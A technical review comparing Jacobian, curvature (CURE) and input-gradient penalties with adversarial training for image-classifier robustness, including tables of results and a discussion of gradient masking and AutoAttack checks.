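| 0 | 99.08% | 0.207 | 88.79% | 0.0121 |
| 0.01 | 98.97% | 0.263 | 88.76% | 0.0180 |
| 0.05 | 98.62% | 0.324 | 88.73% | 0.0244 |
| 0.1 | 98.44% | 0.342 | 89.16% | 0.0269 |
| 0.5 | 96.92% | 0.335 | 89.16% | 0.0342 |
| 1 | 95.24% | 0.335 | 87.82% | 0.0408 |
| 2 | – | – | 86.30% | 0.0483 |
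| 5 | – | – | 81.46% | 0.0460 |

On MNIST, the DeepFool score peaks at λ = 0.1. Raising λ to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 3.2 points and the DeepFool score slightly.

The pattern is different on CIFAR-10, where raising λ to 0.5 nearly triples the DeepFool score without reducing clean accuracy. Raising it from 0.5 to 2 increases the score by another 41% but lowers accuracy by 2.9 points. At λ = 5, both are worse than at λ = 2. Jakubovitz and Giryes chose 0.5 for their main experiments, the largest weight they tested that left accuracy intact, but λ = 2 would suit a user willing to give up a few points of accuracy for a considerably higher score.

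The distance bound may explain why a stronger penalty eventually stops helping. A strong penalty shrinks the gradients, but it also makes it harder for the network to keep the correct logit well above the others. Once the gaps between the correct logit and the others shrink faster than the gradients, the distance to the nearest error falls. The drop in clean accuracy at high λ fits this explanation, since an image is misclassified when the gap becomes negative.

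### The comparison with other methods

The penalties in the paper's main MNIST comparison differ in timing as well as type. The Jacobian penalty, added late, has a DeepFool score of 0.342, while the cross-Lipschitz penalty (0.290) and the input-gradient penalty (0.234) were applied from the start. If all three penalties start late, the Jacobian penalty's lead shrinks from 18% to 14% over cross-Lipschitz and from 46% to 42% over the input gradient, but the ranking stays the same.

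On CIFAR-10, the corresponding scores were 0.0342 for the Jacobian penalty, 0.0208 for cross-Lipschitz and 0.0143 for the input gradient. The paper does not specify when the other two penalties began in that experiment. On CIFAR-100, the Jacobian penalty scored 0.0155 and the input-gradient penalty 0.0076. The cross-Lipschitz penalty took too long to run with 100 classes because it compares every pair of classes.

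The comparison with adversarial training is much less informative. Jakubovitz and Giryes mixed images altered by DeepFool into the ordinary training batches, whereas Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples with a fixed limit on perturbation size. Jakubovitz and Giryes tested several proportions of altered images on MNIST. The DeepFool score fell steadily as the proportion rose, from 0.237 at 10% to 0.187 at 50%, which is below the score of the undefended network. DeepFool keeps its changes as small as possible, so training on its images does little to prepare the network for larger perturbations.

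The main MNIST table lists adversarial training at 0.224, although the best mixture reached 0.237. Using the higher figure reduces the Jacobian penalty's advantage from 53% to 44%. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial-training baseline scored 0.0123, barely above the 0.0121 for no defence, so beating it shows little about how the penalty would compare with PGD training.

Combining the two methods worked better than either alone. Adding perturbed images to the Jacobian penalty raised the CIFAR-10 score from 0.0342 to 0.0603, while clean accuracy fell from 89.16% to 88.49%.

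Besides DeepFool, Jakubovitz and Giryes tested their networks with FGSM and with JSMA, an attack that changes one pixel at a time. The Jacobian penalty did best under FGSM on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under JSMA it did best on CIFAR-10, but the input-gradient penalty was better on MNIST. They attribute this to a mismatch of norms. The Jacobian penalty is designed to increase the ℓ2 distance to an error, whereas JSMA is designed to change as few pixels as possible, by any amount. They did not test the networks with PGD.

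### Later experiments on timing

None of the later experiments described here repeats the MNIST test with a penalty on the size of the gradient or the Jacobian. The closest uses JARN, a method from *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019) that trains a classifier so that a second network classifies its input gradients, after a small transformation, as real images. Using JARN only in the last quarter of the epochs gave about the same robustness as using it throughout. This suggests that such regularization can be left out of the early epochs, but JARN controls what the gradients look like rather than how large they are.

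Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, avoided the main weaknesses of the MNIST test. They fixed the total number of epochs, the starting parameters and the batch order, and varied only the epoch at which training switched from one objective to another. When they switched from standard to adversarial training at epoch 180, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the robust error, averaged over five runs, quickly fell to the level of a network trained adversarially throughout. Extra training can't explain this result, because every network trained for the same number of epochs.

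Most of their work concerns sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM lowers the worst loss within a small distance of the current parameters, much as adversarial training lowers the worst loss near an image. On CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five epochs gave nearly the same test error as using it from the start. Networks that used SAM for the first 80% of training and ordinary training afterwards lost much of the benefit.

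Zhou and colleagues explain this with a stability condition. Let s be the squared Frobenius norm of the loss's Hessian with respect to the parameters, B the batch size, η the learning rate, ρ the size of SAM's perturbation and γ a constant that describes the noise in the gradients. Ordinary training can settle only at solutions where

s ≤ B/(η²γ)

while SAM requires

s(1 + ρ²γs/B) ≤ B/(η²γ)

Ordinary training tends to end close to its own limit, where the stricter SAM condition fails. After the switch, the parameters therefore leave the old solution and move to a flatter one nearby. Halving the second phase's learning rate η at the switch quadruples the right-hand side of the formula, so the old solution may then satisfy the SAM condition and the parameters may stay there. The theory covers SAM with a squared loss, so it is only an analogy for sensitivity penalties.

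Two studies also found little value in the early epochs of adversarial training. *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs* (2020) tested a finished CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples generated from its parameters at earlier epochs. The network classified those from the first epochs almost as well as clean images. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021), replacing PGD with the weaker FGSM for the first 20 epochs improved final robustness.

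Other experiments support the idea that a strong constraint does most harm at the beginning of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) penalised neurons for responding mainly to one class, starting at either epoch 0 or epoch 5. The timing made little difference at the weakest setting, but at the strongest settings the networks penalised from epoch 0 performed significantly worse. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) increased the strength of perturbations to a network's weights during training, and this schedule improved accuracy more when the perturbations were stronger. If sensitivity penalties behave the same way, the advantage of a late start should grow with λ. Jakubovitz and Giryes's timing test can't confirm this, because it gives results for only one weight per penalty.

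However, a late start is not best for every kind of regularisation. *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (2019) studied weight decay, which keeps parameters small, and data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images. Both improved accuracy on new images as much when applied only in the initial epochs as when applied throughout training, but did little when applied only near the end.

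In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) trained small transformers to apply two permutations in sequence, then tested them on pairs of permutations that had not appeared together in training. Ali varied the timing of weight decay while keeping the total amount the same. Weight decay in the first quarter of training gave 15% accuracy on the new pairs, no better than with no weight decay. In the second quarter it gave 93%, and in the last quarter 74%. The pattern did not carry over to a modular arithmetic task, where constant weight decay worked better than a timed window.

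*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) measured robustness to image corruptions rather than to attacks. A stabilising step helped slightly less as it was moved later in training, from epoch 0 to epoch 40.

These experiments measure different outcomes, so they don't contradict the results for adversarial training. They do show that regularisation doesn't always work best when it is added late. For penalties on the gradient or the Jacobian, the direct evidence is still the MNIST table. In that table, a late start looks at least as good as an early one, but the results don't establish that it is better.

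Adding the penalty after standard training can also make the start of the second phase unstable. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the input gradient of Swin-B, a vision transformer, had an average ℓ1 norm on ImageNet of 3,892 after standard training and 37 after adversarial training. A penalty added to a finished network therefore starts with gradients about a hundred times as large as those of a robust network. In their experiments, the norm changed drastically in the first steps, and performance collapsed if the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. They prevented the collapse with an adaptive optimiser and a warm-up learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

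## How close does penalty fine-tuning come to adversarial training?

In the main experiments of two studies, networks fine-tuned with a sensitivity penalty reached 83% to 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) penalized curvature for 20 epochs, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2024) penalized the input gradient for 100 epochs. The 2024 comparison is fairer because its adversarial training also began from a standard checkpoint.

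### Twenty epochs with a curvature penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen curvature fall sharply after adversarial fine-tuning and wanted to know whether that fall causes robustness or only accompanies it. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), lowers the curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. They used it to check whether the network became robust.

The full curvature penalty, ‖H‖_F², equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random directions z with independent Gaussian entries. A good estimate would need many directions, each requiring another backward pass. But only a few of the Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues are large, so CURE uses a single direction, the sign of the input gradient. It penalises the squared difference between the gradients at the clean image and at a point a distance h from it in that direction. Using the gradient itself instead of its sign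 gave almost identical results.

The distance h grows linearly from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then stays fixed. At h = 0 the two gradients are the same and the penalty is zero, so fine-tuning begins as ordinary training. Where the loss is quadratic, the difference between the gradients is proportional to h, so the penalty is proportional to h². After one epoch, when h is 0.3, the penalty is therefore one twenty-fifth of its final strength.

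It is unclear how large a step of 1.5 is, because h could refer to either of two pixel scales. The paper gives pixel values from 0 to 255, and on that scale the step would change each value of a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.03 of a level. If h refers to images rescaled to 0–1, each value would move by about seven levels, close to the attacker's eight. The larger step fits better with the paper's stated reason for using a finite distance, to capture how the gradient varies across a neighbourhood.

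The CURE experiments fine-tuned standard-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Fine-tuning used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, with a learning rate that fell from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. On CIFAR-10, λ was 4 for the ResNet-18 and 8 for a much wider network, WideResNet-28×10. On SVHN, h stayed at 1.25 while λ rose from 4 to 12 in stages. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and under PGD-10 at 12/255 for SVHN.

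| Network and dataset | Standard, clean | CURE, clean | CURE, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 81.2% | 36.3% | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 83.1% | 41.4% | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 96.3% | 91.1% | 28.4% | 93% | 33% |

Twenty epochs of fine-tuning raised robust accuracy substantially, from 0.0% for both CIFAR-10 networks and 0.9% for the SVHN network, but adversarial training still scored 4.4 to 7.4 points higher. On the ResNet-18, CURE kept 1.8 points more clean accuracy than adversarial training, and a stronger penalty might have traded some of that for robustness. That tradeoff can't explain the gap in the other two rows, where adversarial training also has higher clean accuracy.

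Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap may exist because adversarial training has effects that a second-order penalty doesn't capture, or because their values of λ and h may not have been the best. Adding the penalty only after standard training may also contribute. Their adversarial-training figures come from other papers, which trained from scratch with their own recipes, so the comparison uses the same dataset, budget and number of attack steps, but the objective, timing and rest of the training procedure all vary.

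### How much the recipe matters

Changes to the training recipe can shift accuracy by as much as the gap between penalty fine-tuning and adversarial training. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) retrained more than twenty versions of adversarial training under common settings, three times each. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255, PGD adversarial training reached a clean accuracy of 85.4% and a robust accuracy of 46.7% under PGD-20. Adding weight averaging, which evaluates the model using a running average of its parameters instead of their final values, lowered clean accuracy to 82.4% and raised robust accuracy to 54.3%.

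Averaging alone thus added 7.5 points of robust accuracy, about as much as the original gap between CURE and adversarial training on the same kind of network. The improved baseline reaches 54.3%, 18 points ahead of CURE's 36.3%, with slightly higher clean accuracy. CURE might improve with the same aids, but the benchmark doesn't include it. Someone choosing a method today should compare against the 54.3%, but neither figure is much use for judging the curvature penalty as an objective.

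Srinivas and colleagues ran a fairer test in 2022. They compared three ways of training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100: CURE, a penalty on the norm of the input gradient, and adversarial training. Every network trained for 200 epochs with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, so CURE was not applied as a short fine-tuning step, as it usually is. They also tested their own low-curvature networks, which use a smooth activation function with a penalty on its sharpness and limit how much each layer can stretch its input. They attacked the networks using PGD with small ℓ2 budgets and averaged the results over two runs.

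| Training | Clean | Robust, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ε = 0.2 | Gradient norm | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% | 19.7 | 6,062 |
| Low-curvature network | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% | 22.0 | 1,144 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% | 8.9 | 777 |
| CURE | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% | 8.9 | 979 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% | 9.9 | 154 |
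| Adversarial training | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% | 8.0 | 501 |

CURE trails adversarial training by 3.4 points at the smaller budget and 5.9 at the larger one. The late start does not cause this gap, so at least some of CURE's disadvantage comes from its objective. It is uncertain how much of the gap carries over to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because the attacks here are far weaker. An ℓ2 budget of 0.2 spread evenly over an image changes each colour value by less than one level.

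### Does CURE work by lowering the curvature?

The same experiment casts some doubt on the explanation behind CURE. The low-curvature networks had a Hessian norm five times smaller than the standard ones, but their robust accuracy was only about two points higher, and their gradient norm was slightly larger. CURE and the gradient penalty reduced the gradient norm to the same value and gave almost equal robustness, even though CURE left the Hessian norm higher. At these small budgets, most of CURE's benefit probably comes from smaller gradients.

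Low curvature did help once the gradients were small. Combining the low-curvature design with the gradient penalty raised robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 from 38.1% to 42.7%. The distance bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues predicts this gain, since it depends on both gradient size and curvature. But adversarial training was more robust still, even though its Hessian norm was three times that of the combined method, so curvature at the clean image isn't enough to tell which network is more robust.

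*How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measured how far one can move from an image before a network's features stop changing as their derivatives predict. Along random directions, the typical standard-trained network departed from the linear prediction by more than 10% at well under one brightness level per pixel value. In ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets from 0.03 to 5, this distance hardly changed, staying between 0.20 and 0.23 levels. Over the same range of budgets, the mean squared size of the predicted change fell by a factor of about 1,700.

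By this measure, adversarial training makes a network respond less, without making its response linear over a longer distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had concluded that nearly linear behaviour around the images confers robustness. Both findings can hold because CURE concerns the absolute curvature of the loss in the direction where it rises fastest, whereas Szymkowiak and colleagues measured the relative error of a linear prediction for the features in random directions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did find a large relative fall in the curvature of the loss, with adversarial training reducing the ratio of the Hessian norm to the gradient norm from around 10,000 to about 2 in a vision transformer. The general claim that robust networks are nearly linear still seems too broad.

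Recent work mostly uses curvature to fix low-compute forms of adversarial training. Training on FGSM examples can end in catastrophic overfitting, where the network still resists FGSM but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few epochs. GradAlign counters this by penalising gradients that point in different directions at neighbouring points, much as CURE penalises their difference. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it reached 53.0% accuracy under PGD-20, against 42.6% for plain FGSM training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients before and after the attack step, which this kind of training already computes. When the comparison indicates a strongly curved loss, the method shortens the next attack steps rather than adding a penalty.

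### An input-gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simpler idea of penalising the input gradient at clean images, which most researchers considered much weaker than adversarial training. Their loss is

0.8·L + 1.2·(ε/σ)·‖∇ₓL‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The constant σ = 0.225 is the standard deviation used to normalise ImageNet images, and dividing by it converts the budget into the network's input units. Dividing the formula by 0.8 gives the penalty a weight of 1.5, so the formula matches the first-order estimate of the loss under an ℓ∞ attack at 6/255, half as large again as the attack used in the test.

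Both the gradient penalty and adversarial training started from a public Swin-B checkpoint that had undergone standard training on ImageNet. Each then ran for 100 epochs with strong data augmentation, weight averaging and AdamW. Adversarial training used three PGD steps at 4/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
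| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At the usual perturbation budget of 4/255, the gradient penalty achieves 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy and slightly higher clean accuracy, with about five-eighths of the computation. The baseline is strong. A publicly released, adversarially trained Swin-B reaches 56.2% robust accuracy under the same attack.

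This comparison holds the starting point, network, data, number of epochs and most of the recipe fixed, so the 4.5-point gap comes almost entirely from the difference in objectives. However, the penalised run used half the learning rate, batches of 532 images instead of 512, and a higher learning rate during warm-up. Two objectives rarely share a best learning rate, so matching the settings would not have made the comparison fairer. The accuracies come without any measure of variation between runs.

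A stronger penalty narrows the gap a little. Another 30 epochs with weights of 0.6 and 1.4 raised robust accuracy to 52.5%, but clean accuracy fell to about 76.2%. Interpolating between the two penalised networks gives a robust accuracy of about 51.9% at the clean accuracy of adversarial training, which is roughly four points less robust accuracy than adversarial training achieves.

### Why the gap grows with the budget

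The penalty trails adversarial training by 0.4 points at a budget of 1/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that adversarial training might do better at the small budgets if the model were also trained at those budgets. They also tested larger budgets, up to 32/255, with PGD-100, and the gap kept growing but stayed below ten points.

At clean images, the two robust networks are almost indistinguishable. The average ℓ2 norm of the input gradient is 0.31 for both, and the Hessian norm is 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. The networks differ along the path from the clean image to the attacked one. Very close to the clean image, the adversarially trained network has the higher loss. With the penalty, however, the curvature rises steeply a short distance from the image, and the gradient and loss then grow faster than after adversarial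 training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network, which is never trained on the images that larger attacks produce, overfits to clean images.

They also applied the penalty at inputs other than the clean images. Adding random noise to the inputs and fine-tuning for ten more epochs raised robust accuracy from 51.7% to 52.0%. Penalising the gradient at PGD examples gave 56.5%, slightly above adversarial training, but that run lasted one epoch and started from the adversarially trained network. It shows that a gradient penalty can add a little to adversarial training, but it doesn't test whether the penalty could have reached that level alone.

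Another method has the same weakness at large budgets, where multi-step adversarial training is substantially better. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) estimates a network's most sensitive directions from the pattern of active units at the clean image, without differentiating with respect to the input. That pattern describes the network only near that image, and the description fails once a perturbation is large enough to switch many units on or off.

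However, a penalty computed from clean images can work better than training on attacked ones. FGSM training and the ℓ1 gradient penalty are equivalent to first order, but they behaved very differently over 100 epochs on Swin-B. Just before epoch 43, FGSM training, even with random starting points, was 0.8 points less robust under PGD-10 than the gradient penalty. FGSM training then suffered catastrophic overfitting, while the gradient penalty did not. By epoch 57, the FGSM-trained network was 52% accurate under FGSM but 9.8% accurate under PGD-100.

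### The CIFAR-10 repeat

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, using perturbations of up to 8/255. The gradient penalty reached 77.7% accuracy on clean images and 39.6% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training reached 69.8% and 42.1%. The penalty looks strong here, since it was only 2.5 points less accurate under attack and about 8 points more accurate on clean images.

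The baseline in the CIFAR-10 repeat is weak, though. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, a ResNet-18 with plain PGD training reached 85.4% clean accuracy and 44.3% under AutoAttack, and weight averaging raised the robust figure to 50.5%. Both runs are far better than the baseline in clean and robust accuracy. Even standard training reached only 89.4% in the repeat, compared with 94.9% for the ResNet-18 that CURE started from, so the training recipe probably lowered the accuracy of all the networks. The penalised network does beat CURE's ResNet-18, which scored 33.7% in Croce and Hein's tests. The ImageNet result remains the better guide to the size of the gap.

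### Why smooth activation functions matter

Earlier gradient penalties had not come close to adversarial training on ImageNet. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs. Older image networks mostly use ReLU, which has a kink at zero, while Swin uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

To isolate the effect, they took a standard-trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLU units with GELU or SiLU, which are both smooth functions. The swap reduced clean accuracy to 0%, so they retrained each network, including the unaltered ReLU one, for three epochs. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training. Robust accuracy is again measured under AutoAttack at 4/255.

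| Activation | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, robust | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU adds 23 points of robust accuracy under the penalty but only 1 point under adversarial training. With either smooth activation function, the penalty comes within 3 points of adversarial training's robust accuracy and gives slightly higher clean accuracy.

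A single unit that computes ReLU(wx + b) shows what goes wrong. Its slope with respect to x is w when wx + b is positive and 0 when it is negative. To reduce a penalty on that slope, gradient descent uses the slope's derivatives with respect to the parameters. The derivative with respect to b is zero on both sides of the kink, so it gives no information about the effect of b, even though a small change in b can switch the unit on or off and make the slope jump. A smooth activation a(wx + b) has slope w·a′(wx + b), whose derivative with respect to b is w·a″(wx + b). This is generally not zero near the bend, so the optimiser can reduce the slope gradually.

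Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that the gradients of a ReLU network are not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to lower a penalty on them. Adversarial training avoids this problem because it updates the parameters with the ordinary loss and never differentiates a gradient.

The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 16.9% fits this account. The optimiser could not satisfy both parts of the loss at once. If the penalty had only failed to control the gradient away from the training images, the network should still have classified clean images well.

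But some sensitivity penalties do work with ReLU. Jakubovitz and Giryes made ReLU networks more robust with the Jacobian penalty, and Srinivas and colleagues got useful results from a gradient penalty with an activation sharp enough to be nearly a ReLU. Both worked with smaller images, and neither aimed for robustness comparable to that of the ImageNet networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the same penalty weight for all three activations, one strong enough to compete with adversarial training. With a weaker penalty, the ReLU network might not have collapsed, but it would have been less robust. They also kept batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, fixed at its stored statistics throughout, and this could have made recovery harder.

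In adversarial training, making activations smoother can reduce robustness. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained CIFAR networks with a family of activations whose maximum second derivative they could adjust. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 peaked when this value was between 4 and 10, and fell when the activations were smoother or sharper. The pattern held for two network sizes, two datasets and three forms of adversarial training, with one run per setting.

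Ordinary SiLU has a maximum second derivative of 0.5 and GELU of about 0.8, so both are smoother than this optimum. ReLU is the limit as this value goes to infinity. Yu and colleagues explain the pattern as a compromise, because very smooth units limit what the network can represent, while very sharp ones make the loss more sensitive to parameter changes. The best sharpness for a gradient penalty may be different, since a penalty also relies on the second derivative during training.

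### Why the first steps can fail

The size of the initial penalty helps explain why even smooth networks can collapse at the start of fine-tuning. Swin-B has a gradient norm of 3,892, so its penalty starts at about 73, and dividing by σ could make it larger. A network that gives all 1,000 classes equal probability for every image has an input gradient of zero and a cross-entropy loss of only 6.9. Collapsing to that output would therefore cut Swin-B's total loss from about 73 or more to 6.9.

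Two settings besides the low warm-up learning rate help prevent this. The penalty weight rises linearly over the first five epochs, so the penalty doesn't reach full strength while the gradients are still large. AdamW divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients, which stops a huge penalty from producing equally huge steps. CURE similarly ramps up h, and it also uses an adaptive optimiser with a small learning rate. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspect that unsuitable optimisers and learning rates also contributed to the disappointing results of earlier gradient penalties.

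### Does 100 epochs still count as post-processing?

CURE adds only 20 epochs of training to a finished network, while the ImageNet procedure is much longer. Starting from the checkpoint shortened a full run from 300 epochs to 100, but each step with the gradient penalty takes two and a half times as many passes through the network as an ordinary step. The 100 epochs therefore need about as many passes as 250 epochs of standard training. On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty lasted longer than the standard training, at 300 epochs compared with 50.

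Penalty fine-tuning also changes the network a great deal. On ImageNet, the average ℓ2 norm of the network's input gradient falls from 28.7 to 0.31, and clean accuracy drops by 6.4 points. The procedure is post-processing only in the sense that anyone can apply it to a public checkpoint without repeating the original training.

How much the pretrained checkpoint contributes to the final accuracy is unknown. Citing earlier work on adversarial training, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues say that starting from a pretrained model has a measurable effect but leads to qualitatively equivalent results. Their experiment shows that the gradient penalty can nearly match adversarial training when both start from a pretrained checkpoint. They did not train Swin-B with the penalty from random parameters, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty works better when added after standard training than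 when used from the start.

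## Does the robustness survive stronger attacks?

CURE keeps most of its reported robustness under AutoAttack, and the ImageNet gradient penalty passes every check that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran. The robustness of JARN, which trains input gradients to look like images, falls to almost zero. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) finds no sign of gradient masking with the Jacobian penalty, but the penalty also gives little robustness in those tests.

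### How a small gradient can mislead an attack

A network masks its gradients when adversarial examples exist but following the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. The remaining two defences were forms of adversarial training.

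Robustness from sensitivity penalties is suspect because these penalties shrink the gradients that most attacks use. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists Ross and Doshi-Velez's method under "Gradient regularization/masking". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can hinder an attack even when the network is still vulnerable to small perturbations.

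An example with a single input x shows how. Suppose there are two classes, so the network errs once the loss exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The data point is at x = 0, the attacker may move it by up to 0.03 in either direction, and the loss is

L(x) = 0.1 + 100 · max(0, x − 0.01)

The loss stays at 0.1 until x = 0.01, then climbs steeply and passes 0.69 at about x = 0.016, well within the budget. But the gradient at the data point is zero, so a gradient penalty there is also zero, the first-order formula gives an infinite distance to the error, and a gradient attack that starts there never moves. PGD from a random starting point would land on the slope about a third of the time. An attack that tries different values of x and compares the losses would also find the error.

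A small but nonzero gradient is less of a problem for an attack. Under an ℓ∞ budget, FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so they move the image just as far whether the gradient is tiny or large. They fail if the computer rounds the gradient to zero or if the gradient points the wrong way. If the flat part of the example sloped slightly downwards to the right, the attack would move left, away from the error.

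Rounding can happen when a network is very confident. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant changes no prediction, but it pushes the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Their improved PGD left it at 79.7% accuracy when it used the cross-entropy loss, while the full AutoAttack reduced it to 40.2%. One of the two PGD versions in AutoAttack therefore uses a loss based on a ratio of logit differences:

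−(z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Rescaling all the logits multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong class at a time.

A network can shrink its input gradient, but not its Jacobian, just by becoming more confident. Surviving an attack that uses only cross-entropy is therefore weak evidence that a network trained with an input-gradient penalty is robust.

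### How to check for masking

Most checks compare an attack that should be stronger with one that should be weaker. Many gradient steps should work at least as well as one, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that only queries the network. If the weaker attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Athalye and colleagues add that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points within the budget should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

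Other checks vary the budget ε: robust accuracy should fall as ε grows and reach zero when ε is unlimited, because the attacker can then turn every image the same uniform grey. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses this check alongside AutoAttack. Gomes also treats a large gap between FGSM and much stronger attacks as a warning sign.

Adding steps and restarts to one attack does not replace testing with different kinds of attack. In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, AutoAttack was stronger than 50 runs of PGD with 500 steps each. AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found gradient masking in two defences because a gradient-free attack was stronger than AutoAttack. For one of them, giving AutoAttack more steps and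 restarts lowered accuracy by about another nine points.

### CURE under AutoAttack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran several of these checks on their WideResNet, which had scored 41.4% under PGD-20. Raising the number of steps to 40 or 100 lowered this only to 41.1%. Accuracy was 44.5% under SPSA, a gradient-free attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly perturbed images. This higher accuracy is expected because SPSA should be the weaker attack. They also compared SPSA with PGD-100 image by image on 1,000 images, and the results were similar on all but a few.

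Croce and Hein later tested CURE with AutoAttack, using a WideResNet that CURE's authors supplied. The table compares CURE with adversarial training and JARN on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The middle columns give robust accuracy under three of AutoAttack's four components. Both PGD versions take 100 steps.

| Network | Originally reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
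|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, WideResNet | 41.4% | 41.7% | 38.5% | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 36.3% | 36.7% | 33.7% | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| JARN | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

AutoAttack lowered CURE's scores by 2.9 and 2.6 points, about the same as the 3.0 points for adversarial training. These drops were small for the time. Of the 49 non-randomised models Croce and Hein tested, 13 lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30.

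CURE's drop came from the change of loss function. A 100-step attack with cross-entropy left the WideResNet at 41.7% accuracy, and switching to the logit ratio lowered this to 38.5%. Adding more steps with cross-entropy would not have revealed the drop. Under the stronger attack, CURE is 5.5 points behind adversarial training on a similar network, slightly more than the 4.4 points in the original comparison.

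A related penalty held up even better. Qin and colleagues penalised the difference between the loss and its linear estimate at adversarial examples instead of clean images. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.8%, the same as they had reported under a much more compute-intensive attack with 180 restarts. Encouraging a nearly linear loss therefore doesn't have to mask gradients, although this method also needs computation to find adversarial examples.

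### The Jacobian penalty is weak but not masked

Gomes trained CIFAR-10 networks with a Jacobian penalty, using three penalty weights, and compared them with other defences. The table gives accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. The last row shows a network that suffered catastrophic overfitting during FGSM training, a clear case of gradient masking.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-25 | SPSA | AutoAttack |
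|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | 71.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| CURE | 77.5% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 48.0% | 33.5% |
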